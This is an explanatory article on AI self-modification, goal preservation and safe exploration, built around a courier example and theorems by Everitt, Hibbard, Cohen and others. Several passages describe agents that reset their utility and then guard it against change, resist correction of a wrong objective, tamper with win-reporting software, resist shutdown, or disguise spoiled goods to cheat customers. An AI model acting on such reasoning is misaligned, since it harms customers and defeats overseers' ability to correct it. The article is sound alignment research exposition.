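# Would an advanced AI system rewrite itself to avoid repeating a costly decision?

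## What is the difference between learning from a loss and rewriting oneself?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, self-modification is a change that an agent chooses to make to the rule by which it acts, its method of reaching decisions, or its goals. Interest in the subject comes from the worry that a capable system that has just made a costly mistake might blame its way of deciding and replace it, with results that its designers might neither want nor foresee. It is hard to say whether a system would have reason to do this, because most of what people call learning from a mistake requires no rewriting.

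### The parts of an agent

An agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions, such as a chess program, a delivery robot or a person. Its history is everything it has done and observed so far. A policy is the rule that maps every possible history to a next action. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) see "no real distinction between an agent and a policy".

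A policy specifies which actions an agent takes, but not how the agent arrives at them. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* therefore separates the agent function, which maps observations to actions, from the agent program, which computes that mapping. Two chess programs may play the same move in every position even though one searches ahead and the other looks up its moves in an enormous table. The decision procedure, the method by which an agent turns beliefs and an objective into choices, is part of the program. It includes the agent's search methods and its decision theory, the principle by which it ranks its options. An agent can replace its procedure without changing its policy, for example by switching to code that makes the same choices faster.

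Beliefs are the probabilities that an agent assigns to what it will observe next. The objective is what the agent is trying to bring about, and theorists usually write it as a utility function, which assigns a number to each history. A discount function sets how much an outcome counts depending on when it arrives. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives an outcome t steps ahead a weight w(t) and requires the weights to have a finite sum. The common choice is geometric, w(t) = γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 that is ten steps ahead counts for about 3.5 now. Another choice gives full weight to every step up to some horizon and none after it, so the agent is indifferent to what happens later.

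### One closed bridge

A courier makes one delivery a day and can take a bridge or a detour. Taking the bridge earns 10 if it is open and loses 100 if it is closed, because the goods spoil. The detour earns 0. The courier thinks there is a 75% chance that the bridge never closes and a 25% chance that it closes at random on one day in five. On the first morning, the chance of a closure is 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%, so the expected value of taking the bridge is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5. The courier takes the bridge, finds it closed and loses 100.

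Suppose first that the courier updates its beliefs. The closure rules out the hypothesis that the bridge never closes, so all the probability moves to the other hypothesis, and the estimated chance of a closure rises from 5% to 20%. The bridge is now worth 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 100 = −12. Any estimate above one in eleven, about 9%, would have made the detour better. The courier switches to the detour using the same procedure as the day before. It estimates the chance of a closure, works out the expected value of each route, and takes the route with the higher value. The loss doesn't show that the courier decided badly, because the bridge was the right choice at a 5% risk, and a courier with the same information should choose it again.

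In outside training, by contrast, developers change a system's behavior without the system choosing to change. Suppose a courier picks its route with a neural network that its developers trained and then froze, and the network's inputs include the address and the weather but no record of past closures. Without further training, the courier would drive to the bridge again the next morning. But overnight the developers run a training algorithm on the day's record, and the −100 lowers the probability that the network will pick the bridge.

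In deployed reinforcement learning, where a system improves through numerical rewards, developers usually train a policy, freeze it on release, and train again once its performance has dropped. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this "train-then-fix" and argues instead for learning that never stops. One of its examples is Cursor Tab, a code-completion system whose developers gather fresh user data and release an updated model every one and a half to two hours. Even at that speed, the changes come from a process outside the model.

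In self-modification, the courier itself changes its program. It compares its current program with others it might have and installs one that it expects to serve its objective better. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models each action as a pair consisting of something the agent does in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that always chooses to keep its current policy never modifies itself. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) similarly treats self-modification as changes to the components that govern an agent's own learning and decision-making. One working example is the agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), which writes edits to its own weights and keeps an edit only if a run on reserved tasks confirms that it improves performance.

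In this example, the courier can do no better by rewriting itself than by keeping its old procedure. Suppose that on the evening after the closure it replaces its whole procedure with the rule "never take this bridge". The old procedure would have sent it by the detour the next day anyway, so the new rule saves nothing. The new rule may well leave the courier worse off, because if the city later rebuilds the bridge (a possibility that a fuller set of hypotheses would include), the old procedure would take the courier back across for 10 a day, while the new rule would keep it on the detour.

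### How a program that learns can follow a single policy

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps a table of estimates of what each action is worth in each situation. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and after each result it moves that action's estimate some way towards what happened. Everitt and colleagues say in passing that such a program never modifies its policy, even though its map from situations to actions keeps changing.

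The courier's numbers show why. Treat each day as a separate problem, start the estimate for the bridge at 4.5, and let the program move it a tenth of the way towards each new result. After the closure the estimate becomes 4.5 + 0.1 × (−100 − 4.5) = −5.95, which is below the detour's 0, and the program switches. The table has changed, and so has the choice. But a policy in the sense of Everitt and colleagues takes the whole history as its input, and the starting estimates, the update rule and the history together settle what stands in the table. So before the first delivery somebody could have written out the following list:

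- no deliveries yet: take the bridge
- one delivery by the bridge, open: take the bridge (the estimate is now 5.05)
- one delivery by the bridge, closed: take the detour

and so on for every longer history. The closure determines which line of the list applies. It does not alter the list. (Q-learning programs usually also try actions at random now and then, in which case each line holds probabilities instead of a single action.)

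Whether a change counts as learning or rewriting depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the agent. If the update rule runs inside the courier, its switch to the detour is learning within a fixed policy. If developers apply the same rule overnight to a frozen courier, the same change is training from outside. More generally, Abel and colleagues prove that any agent in any environment behaves as if it were switching among a set of other policies in response to experience, and that there are infinitely many such sets. The courier that updates its beliefs can be described as holding two simple policies, "always the bridge" and "always the detour", and moving from one to the other at the first closure. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) similarly treats swapping one learning algorithm for another as a problem of policy selection within ordinary continual learning.

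Self-modification can still be distinguished from learning, even though a courier that rewrites its code also does so in response to its history, and an observer could write one long list covering its behaviour before and after the rewrite. The test is to compare, for any history, what the original policy prescribes with what the agent now does. For the Q-learning courier, the two always agree. For the courier that installed "never take this bridge", they differ on the histories in which the city rebuilds the bridge. The model of Everitt and colleagues allows this comparison because it records the successor's policy as part of the action. A rewrite that only saves computing time changes the program but not the policy, so it produces no disagreement.

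The argument also applies to systems that don't use tables. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods that train a system on a whole family of tasks, so that it can afterwards adapt to a new task using only its memory. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tests such systems on prediction problems and on bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, similar to the courier's. Outside training had produced policies that did their own learning, and they behaved much like ideal agents that update their beliefs by the rules of probability and act as well as those beliefs allow.

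Large language models may already learn from a loss without rewriting themselves, since their behaviour changes with the text in the prompt while their weights stay the same. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt a task repeatedly, with all earlier attempts and their numerical scores in the prompt. The answers improved as the record grew, which their paper, *Reward Is Enough*, interprets as reinforcement learning inside a fixed network. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, doubt that the scores cause the improvement. When they inverted, randomised or removed the scores, the improvement hardly changed. In a stricter comparison across six models, with the earlier attempts held constant, only 14 of 360 pairings of a model with a coding problem showed an improvement that depended on correct scores.

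When Kwon and colleagues showed a nine-billion-parameter model ten earlier attempts at a problem with their true scores, the rate at which it reproduced the lowest-scoring attempt rose from 0.7% to 2.5%. Song and colleagues saw performance fall when they removed the reward, so the two groups disagree on a point of fact. Kwon and colleagues also used only small or mid-sized models, so the strongest systems remain untested. Still, a fixed policy over histories has room to learn but can learn badly, responding to a record of failure by repeating the failure.

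### When rewriting could pay

An ideal agent's learning is good by construction and in place from the start. Compare two policies for the courier's first two days, judged before the first delivery. Taking the bridge on both days has an expected value of 4.5 + 4.5 = 9. Taking it on the first day, and again on the second unless it was closed on the first, is worth 9.6, because this avoids the 5% chance of facing a second day worth −12. An agent that chooses the best policy at the outset therefore chooses one that already contains the response to a closure. Hibbard makes a similar point about beliefs. An agent has to look back and check which model fits its history, because it cannot use its present model to look ahead and find that another predicts better. Belief updating does this check, so Hibbard counts the improvement of the model as "already implicit" in the framework.

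An ideal agent therefore learns from its losses without modifying itself. Hibbard also proves that such an agent would keep its policy when offered others, but only if it discounts the future at a constant geometric rate and its environment can neither read nor alter its program. He notes that AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, is uncomputable. Without these idealisations, rewriting can matter for agents with limited computation, agents whose procedure others can read, and agents whose preferences change over time. The rest of the subject is organised around these three cases.

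Every real agent has limited computation. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing an action takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A chess program that is certain to find the right move, for example, may take 10^50 times too long. They propose looking for the best program a given machine can run, which makes the program itself the thing to improve. If the courier's daily calculation uses 1 unit of time and fuel, the crude rule "take the detour" saves that unit every day for as long as the bridge stays bad. When an agent has to approximate, a loss can reveal a flaw in its search method as well as a fact about its environment.

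If others can read an agent's decision procedure, they can plan around it. Suppose a bridge keeper can read the courier's program. He can also close the bridge, at a small cost to himself, and demand 8 to reopen it. A courier that judges each demand on its merits will pay, because paying leaves it with 10 − 8 = 2 and the detour leaves it with 0. The keeper sees this in the code and makes the demand every day. If the program visibly refuses all such demands, he has no reason to close the bridge, and the courier collects the full 10. Better beliefs wouldn't solve the problem, because the courier could know everything about the keeper and still pay him 8 a day.

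Preferences can also shift without new information. For example, the courier might give weight 1 to today and weight ½ to every later day when considering a repair with a value of −6 on the day of the work and +10 the day after. On Monday, it values doing the repair on Tuesday at ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = +2. On Tuesday, it values the same repair at ½ × 10 − 6 = −1 and puts it off. The courier therefore has a reason on Monday to install a rule requiring the repair on Tuesday, since it would not otherwise do it. Geometric weights never produce this reversal, because bringing both outcomes a day closer multiplies their values by the same factor.

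## When does a past loss give an agent reason to rewrite itself?

An agent that plans ahead will compare the cost of a rewrite now with the gains it expects from deciding better later. Suppose the courier's route planner stops searching after a minute. A minute is usually enough, but on one day in ten the orders are so complicated that the planner misses a good route, and the courier earns 100 less than it could have. More experience of such days doesn't help, because the courier already knows they happen and still can't find the route in time. A better search method would find it, but installing the method would cost 50 in lost work today.

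### The condition for a rewrite

Let p be the chance that the situation recurs on any given day, G the gain each time from handling it with the new procedure instead of the old one, C the cost of the change and γ the discount factor. A gain tomorrow counts with weight γ, a gain the day after with weight γ², and so on. The rewrite is worth making if

pG(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) > C, which is the same as pG × γ/(1 − γ) > C.

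Here pG is 0.1 × 100 = 10 a day. With γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 9, so the new planner is worth 90 and the courier pays the 50. With γ = 0.5, they add up to 1, so the new planner is worth only 10 and the courier keeps the faulty one.

The condition doesn't include the loss that prompted the courier to consider a rewrite, because the courier is down by that amount whether or not it rewrites itself. The loss matters only as evidence about p and G. Suppose the courier put p at 2% before the loss. The new planner was then worth 0.02 × 100 × 9 = 18, and the courier was right not to adopt it. If the loss raises the estimate to 10%, the planner is worth 90 and the courier should adopt it. A colleague's account of the same trouble could have had the same effect without the courier losing anything, while an enormous loss from an accident that cannot recur gives it no reason to change.

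The right way to estimate G is to compare the new procedure with what the old one would do next time, after it has learned from the loss. Comparing the new procedure with what happened on the day of the loss can easily overestimate G. In the closed bridge example, both procedures would lead to the same result next time, so G was zero and no rewrite could be worthwhile, however few resources it took.

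Even when the condition holds, the agent may do better to wait, because the condition compares rewriting now only with never rewriting. Suppose the 10% is an average, and the courier thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The net value of rewriting today is 90 − 50 = 40. If the courier could learn from its old records by tomorrow which figure is right, it could rewrite only in the 18% case, where the net value is 162 − 50 = 112. That plan is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 112, or about 50, today, which is more than 40. One loss is often weak evidence, so a patient agent can have good reason to investigate before rewriting itself.

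An impatient agent has less reason to repair itself. In the planner example, the break-even discount factor is five sixths, or about 0.83. At 0.8 the new planner is worth 40 and the courier doesn't install it, whereas at 0.99 it is worth 990. Designers who make a system short-sighted to discourage it from changing its own code should therefore expect it to leave its faults unrepaired as well.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

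The agent has to measure G by its present objective, because that is the only objective it has when it makes the decision. Suppose someone offers the courier a free program that would turn it into a collector of bottles. The courier would refuse, even if its successor would be superb at collecting bottles and rate its own life very highly. The present courier cares about deliveries, which bring it 10 a day, and from tomorrow there would be none. At γ = 0.9, the change is worth −90 to it.

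Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal from change, because the agent is more likely to achieve it if its future versions also pursue it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Omohundro reasoned from microeconomics, without speculating about machine psychology, and that nobody needs to program such a drive in deliberately. *Instrumental succession* explains that he used "drive" to mean a tendency, not a felt urge.

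Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims are useful for a wide range of goals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* provides some support for goal preservation. It used decision theory to work out what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random, and found a bias towards keeping those desires.

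The strength of the reason depends on the agent's patience, as it did with repairs. For a courier with γ = 0.5, becoming a bottle collector is worth −10, compared with −90 for the patient courier. The less patient courier would therefore make the change for a bonus of 50 today, measured by its present objective, while the patient courier would refuse.

An agent can also have a reason to rewrite itself without being likely to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a parallel argument, that agents will resist shutdown because staying active helps with most goals. An agent may have many final goals at once, so the argument holds only if staying active serves the whole set rather than just one of them. The same applies to goal preservation. For example, a courier that values both deliveries and its owner's approval might let the owner change how it counts deliveries.

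Hibbard formalized the argument in his Proposition 4, the result that an ideal agent keeps its policy. At each step the agent picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value, and it switches policy only if doing so gives a strictly higher value.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history a rival policy is strictly better than the current one. The rival's value is an average over the possible next observations, so the rival must do strictly better after at least one of them. At that point both values include the same utility for the history so far, and both multiply everything later by the same γ. Cancelling these shows that the rival's next choice of action and policy is better than the current policy's. But the current policy, by definition, always makes the best choice available, so no such rival exists.

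Hibbard concludes that the agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting. Either change would alter what its successor does, and the agent judges those actions by its current utility function and discount factor. He adds that this agrees with Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier result about the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is useful according to the current one.

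### The model of Everitt and colleagues

The proviso about strict improvement matters because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard proves only that one of the best policies leaves the agent unmodified. Other policies that the agent rates equally highly might still rewrite it. Hibbard's result also holds even for an agent that doesn't know that rewriting itself will affect its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues wanted a result that covers every optimal policy, so they had to specify how the agent evaluates policies.

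In Everitt and colleagues' model, as in Hibbard's, the agent chooses its next policy along with each action, but it picks the policy by name. The names could be computer programs, and there are always more policies than names, so some policies have none. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses a utility function along with each action, and its successor does whatever is best by that function. This allows much the same changes, since for any policy there is a utility function that gives maximum utility for following it. Utilities run from 0 to 1 per step, and the agent discounts them geometrically. The agent can make any change at any time, and making a change carries no penalty in itself. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers, because an agent that declines every harmful change when all changes are available will also decline harmful changes when fewer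 are available.

Agents in this model can differ in two respects: whether they score the future by the utility function they have now or by the one they are about to install, and whether they expect their present policy or the new one to choose their later actions. Write u and π for the present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ for the ones an action would install. E stands for the expected value, and V(π) for the value of the future if π makes the choices. The three kinds of agent value an action as follows:

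- hedonistic: E[u′ + γV(π)]
- ignorant: E[u + γV(π)]
- realistic: E[u + γV(π′)]

To see the difference, give the courier a utility of 1 for each day with a successful delivery and 0 for each day without. Deliveries succeed on 80% of days, and γ is 0.9, so the weights from today onwards add up to 10. The courier discovers that it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the courier would still make today's delivery, but its successor, which values every outcome equally, would stay at the depot for good.

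| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of installing "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic courier scores each day by the utility function it will have on that day. For such an agent, installing the constant function is always an optimal choice (Theorem 14). No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the constant function reaches that ceiling with certainty. The same result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its successor's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that plays by typing its moves and finds that the text interface also accepts a command to reset its utility function. Once it uses the command, it no longer needs to win. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving, so that nobody can change the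 function back. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down, and Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

The ignorant courier scores the future by its present objective, but it assumes that its present policy will keep making the choices even if it installs a different one. Two policies that differ only in a single self-modification therefore have the same value for it (Theorem 15), because it predicts the same future under both. It has no reason to change itself or to avoid doing so, and it may wreck itself by accident. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself in this sense. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world.

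The realistic courier sees that its successor would stay at the depot and counts the missed deliveries as losses. By Theorem 16, if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic measure, then every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the first policy chose a successor that would act badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, this flaw lowers the value of the chosen pair of action and successor, and the same action combined with the original policy would have been worth more. But the first policy chooses the best available pair, so its successor must act optimally. The same reasoning applies to the successor's choice of its own successor.

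The theorem allows harmless rewrites, such as faster code that makes the same choices, and designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. It also allows a successor that would behave badly in situations that its choices and its predecessors' choices will never bring about. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess program won't redefine winning but could still tamper with the software that reports who has won.

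### The assumptions that carry the result

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, because the realistic measure adds up utility according to that function. The conditions under which an agent can keep using this measure are more informative. They explain how an agent could ever satisfy the rewrite condition when the theorem seems to rule out any gain from rewriting.

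The theorem requires the agent's first policy to be optimal. An optimal policy already contains the best response to every loss, so G in the rewrite condition is zero for any change of procedure and negative for any change that makes the successor act worse by the present objective. The courier with the one-minute planner could gain from a rewrite because its first policy was not optimal. But an agent with a suboptimal policy can also misjudge its repairs, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will help.

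Discounting also has to be geometric, because otherwise today's agent may want to bind or replace tomorrow's, as the courier did over Tuesday's repair.

Finally, what the agent expects to observe must not depend on which policy or utility function it installs. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable if nothing outside the agent can observe or affect its internals. The assumption fails when others read the agent's code and respond to it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists such cases as exceptions to goal preservation, and gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. The agent still judges the change by its old goals, which it expects the change to help achieve.

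Even where all the assumptions hold, the result also creates problems for designers. If they gave the agent the wrong utility function and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they intended the utility function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because trying actions at random now and then tends to lower expected utility by its current beliefs. A courier that stopped exploring after the closure might never find out that the city had rebuilt the bridge.

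### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. People who expect a superintelligent system to guard its goals usually also hold that it could have almost any goal, however pointless, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it still has.

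The discussion under *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan's LessWrong post presenting the paper, includes the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night, and when a friend offers her cake on Tuesday, she declines. On Monday there was no cake to eat, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal, so she never neglected a goal while she had it.

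The natural objection is that on Monday night she could foresee what would happen on Tuesday. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection and reply that the goal is a special kind of means. It is normally irrational to throw away something today that you will need tomorrow. But if an agent throws away the goal itself, the failure comes only after the agent no longer has the goal, so it isn't a failure by any standard the agent holds at that point.

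A critic in the same discussion answers with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. The critic argues that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because means-rationality is about taking the necessary means to one's ends, and she refuses those means while she still wants a blue wall. The critic's argument does not depend on whether she counts as having failed on the second day.

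Other commenters suspected that Southan and colleagues had described a myopic agent, one that cares only about the current step. Such an agent would indeed have no reason to protect its goal. If the courier were myopic, γ would be zero and it would give no weight to losing every future delivery. One of these commenters added that the myopia has to be extreme, because an agent that plans even two steps ahead normally expects to lose by changing its goal. Southan replied that myopia is irrelevant to the argument, which is about what rationality forbids, not what any agent will do.

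One commenter contrasted two agents. The first, the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, scores all future states by the values it has now, so it keeps its goal. The second, the hedonistic agent, scores each state by the values it will have at the time, so it would like to switch at once to a goal that is trivially easy to meet. Southan accepted neither description, saying that abandoning a goal doesn't have to satisfy anything and only leaves nothing dissatisfied. On this view, a missed cake counts against Ronya only if she still wants it. She has zero failures whether she keeps the goal or drops it, so she has no reason to do either.

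An agent could work like that, and if so, goal preservation doesn't follow from means-rationality alone. But Theorem 16 still holds, because it concerns agents that score the future by their present utility function, and dropping the goal scores worse by that function. Southan also concedes that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, is usually rational, and may be what a superintelligent system does for reasons other than instrumental rationality. One commenter offered such reasons: humans mostly care about things in a way that makes them want to go on caring, current AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but noted that it is narrower than the convergence thesis, which was supposed to cover minds quite unlike any we know. How far an AI system would guard its goals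 then depends on which scoring rule its training produces, which the theorems can't determine.

The same discussion includes a warning that goal preservation may not protect a safety constraint. Imagine a machine whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. If it is sure that killing could never get it more paperclips in any situation it will face, then deleting the clause about killing is no worse by its present goal, and it may do so. The change is harmless in the sense of Theorem 16, but in practice only if the machine's forecast is right. An agent that assigned even a small probability to a situation in which the clause would matter would have a reason to keep it.

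### Repair by the agent's own standards

Southan and colleagues consider agents with a clear goal, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI systems to start with a tangle of drives. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the heading *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they agree that a system able to improve itself probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. But it will fix what it considers a flaw, and its makers may not agree on what counts as one. A serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined doesn't become kinder as a result, and is probably more dangerous.

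They think goal preservation gives little protection to good values that training has only partly instilled. When drives conflict, the system has to use its other drives to settle the conflict, and kindness may not be among them. They think an AI with something like human curiosity might decide on reflection that it doesn't want it, and replace it with a calculation of what new information is worth. Any humane goals that engineers had instilled could disappear in the same way. This argument goes beyond the theorems, which assume a single utility function from the start and don't cover how a mixture of drives would stabilize. The supplement relies on analogy and offers no model of the process. Its narrower claim, that a system repairs itself by its own standards, does follow from the rewrite condition, because the agent measures G by its own objective.

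Suppose the courier's objective is to maximize the money it keeps, and on one day in ten it pays 100 to customers whose goods have spoiled. It can spend 50 on the better route planner, or 20 on a routine that disguises spoiled goods so that nobody claims compensation. Either change saves the full 100 each time. With γ = 0.9, the expected future savings are worth 90, so the net gain is 90 − 50 = 40 from the planner and 90 − 20 = 70 from the disguise. The courier therefore installs the disguise and cheats its customers.

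## What could stop an agent from learning the right lesson?

The courier that disguises spoiled goods has learned the right lesson, judged by its own objective. But an agent can also fail by its own standards. It may not survive the loss it would have learned from, it may be unable to check the program that will replace it, or it may misjudge what that program will do.

### Traps

The rewrite condition adds up gains over the later days on which the same situation recurs. If the courier's van falls through a bridge and sinks, the courier has no later days, so it gains nothing from the lesson. In reinforcement learning, a trap is a set of situations from which the agent can never return to the others. The agent can survive in a trap. For example, a courier that permanently loses its licence can still plan deliveries but cannot make any.

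*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from any error. Some researchers assume an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. Others let the developers reset the agent from time to time, or judge it only on how well it does from its current situation. An agent in Hell would meet that last standard whatever it did, since all its actions there are equally bad.

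*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works out what happens to asymptotically optimal agents in environments with traps. In any computable environment, the reward such an agent can expect eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. Past mistakes don't count against the agent under this standard, but meeting it still requires a great deal of exploration.

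Suppose the courier has driven through a flooded tunnel nine times, found nothing good there and decided never to do it again. Everything it has seen is also consistent with an environment where a tenth trip brings the maximum reward forever after. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in such an environment too, and it has to make the tenth trip to find out whether it is in one. The same argument applies to an eleventh trip, and to any other sequence of actions the agent keeps having the chance to try. If each trip has a 1% chance of destroying the courier, its chance of surviving 500 trips is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the trips continue.

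Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, such an agent will either destroy itself or become incapacitated, meaning that it no longer gets any real opportunity to destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, that would mean losing much of its ability to act. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. The asymptotically optimal agents that researchers have designed so far would try everything even without that assumption.

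An agent that weighs the expected gain from exploring against the expected loss can avoid this outcome. In one example, an agent chooses between two options. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a plan that tries the second option once at the start is worth 0.5875 a step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the second option at step 100 and still gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the option will ever give a reward drops below 1%, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore stops exploring, even though it may be missing an option that gives twice the reward.

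### Pessimism and mentors

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a cautious agent. It ranks its hypotheses about the world by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value under those hypotheses. On its first morning, the courier gave 75% to a bridge that never closes and 25% to a bridge that closes one day in five. Under this rule with β = 0.7, it would consider only the first hypothesis and take the bridge. With β = 0.95, it would consider both and take the detour, because the bridge is worth −12 under the second.

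The cautious courier never loses 100 at the bridge, but if the bridge is always open, the courier never finds out. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for the agent. The agent hands over a decision when it thinks the mentor might do much better than the agent would in its own worst case. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over a decision falls to zero.

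Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as its designers choose, never cause an unprecedented event before its mentor does. The result covers every event up to a chosen level of complexity, so the designers don't have to define each disaster in advance. In principle, an agent's first rewrite of itself could be such an event. However, the calculations are intractable in general.

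Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap with a permanent penalty of 30 per step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and, averaged over 20 runs, earned more reward than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee is safe only while it explores, and can still end up in disaster by acting on a mistaken belief.

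Since a mentor's time is limited, designers would like the agent to ask for help less and less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper also proves that an agent can safely ask less and less often if two conditions hold. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a class that an agent could learn if no mistake were fatal, and an action the mentor chose in one situation must be almost as good in similar situations.

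In *Safe Learning*, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that also have to earn reward. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the agent's average shortfall per step shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. With n = 10, halving the bound takes about four million (2^22) times as many steps.

### Proof before rewriting

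An agent can get stuck with a bad rewrite. Once the courier installs a successor, the successor decides whether to change back, and one that collects bottles won't. The courier therefore has a reason to check a successor before installing it.

The strictest check on a self-rewrite is a proof. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that runs two processes side by side. One interacts with the world, while the other starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, code, environment and utility function and searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now gives higher expected utility than continuing with the old one. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof search.

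If a Gödel machine carries on without rewriting itself, it keeps searching for proofs, so the theorem takes into account the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The courier that was better off checking its old records before buying a route planner could not have proved that it should buy the planner at once. But a Gödel machine skips any improvement it can't prove useful, which may be most improvements in a world it knows only through observation. Today's self-editing coding agents test the result of a change instead of requiring a proof.

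### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proof has particular trouble approving a successor that also relies on proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose the courier takes a route only after proving, in some formal theory T, that the route is safe. It considers installing a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. It can't check the successor's routes one by one, because a courier that could already work them all out wouldn't need the successor. It has to argue in general terms:

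1. The successor will take a route only if T proves that the route is safe.
2. If T proves that a route is safe, then the route is safe.
3. So any route that the successor takes will be safe.

The courier has to prove all of this in T, and it gets stuck at step 2. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only if it can prove X itself. So if T could prove step 2 for every route, it would also prove that every route is safe, including one over a collapsed bridge.

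The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Let X be "the bridge is safe", and suppose that T proves "if T proves X, then X". Adding the assumption that X is false to T gives a larger theory, which can prove that T does not prove X. But T fails to prove X exactly when the larger theory is consistent. So the larger theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since assuming that X is false leads to a contradiction, T proves X.

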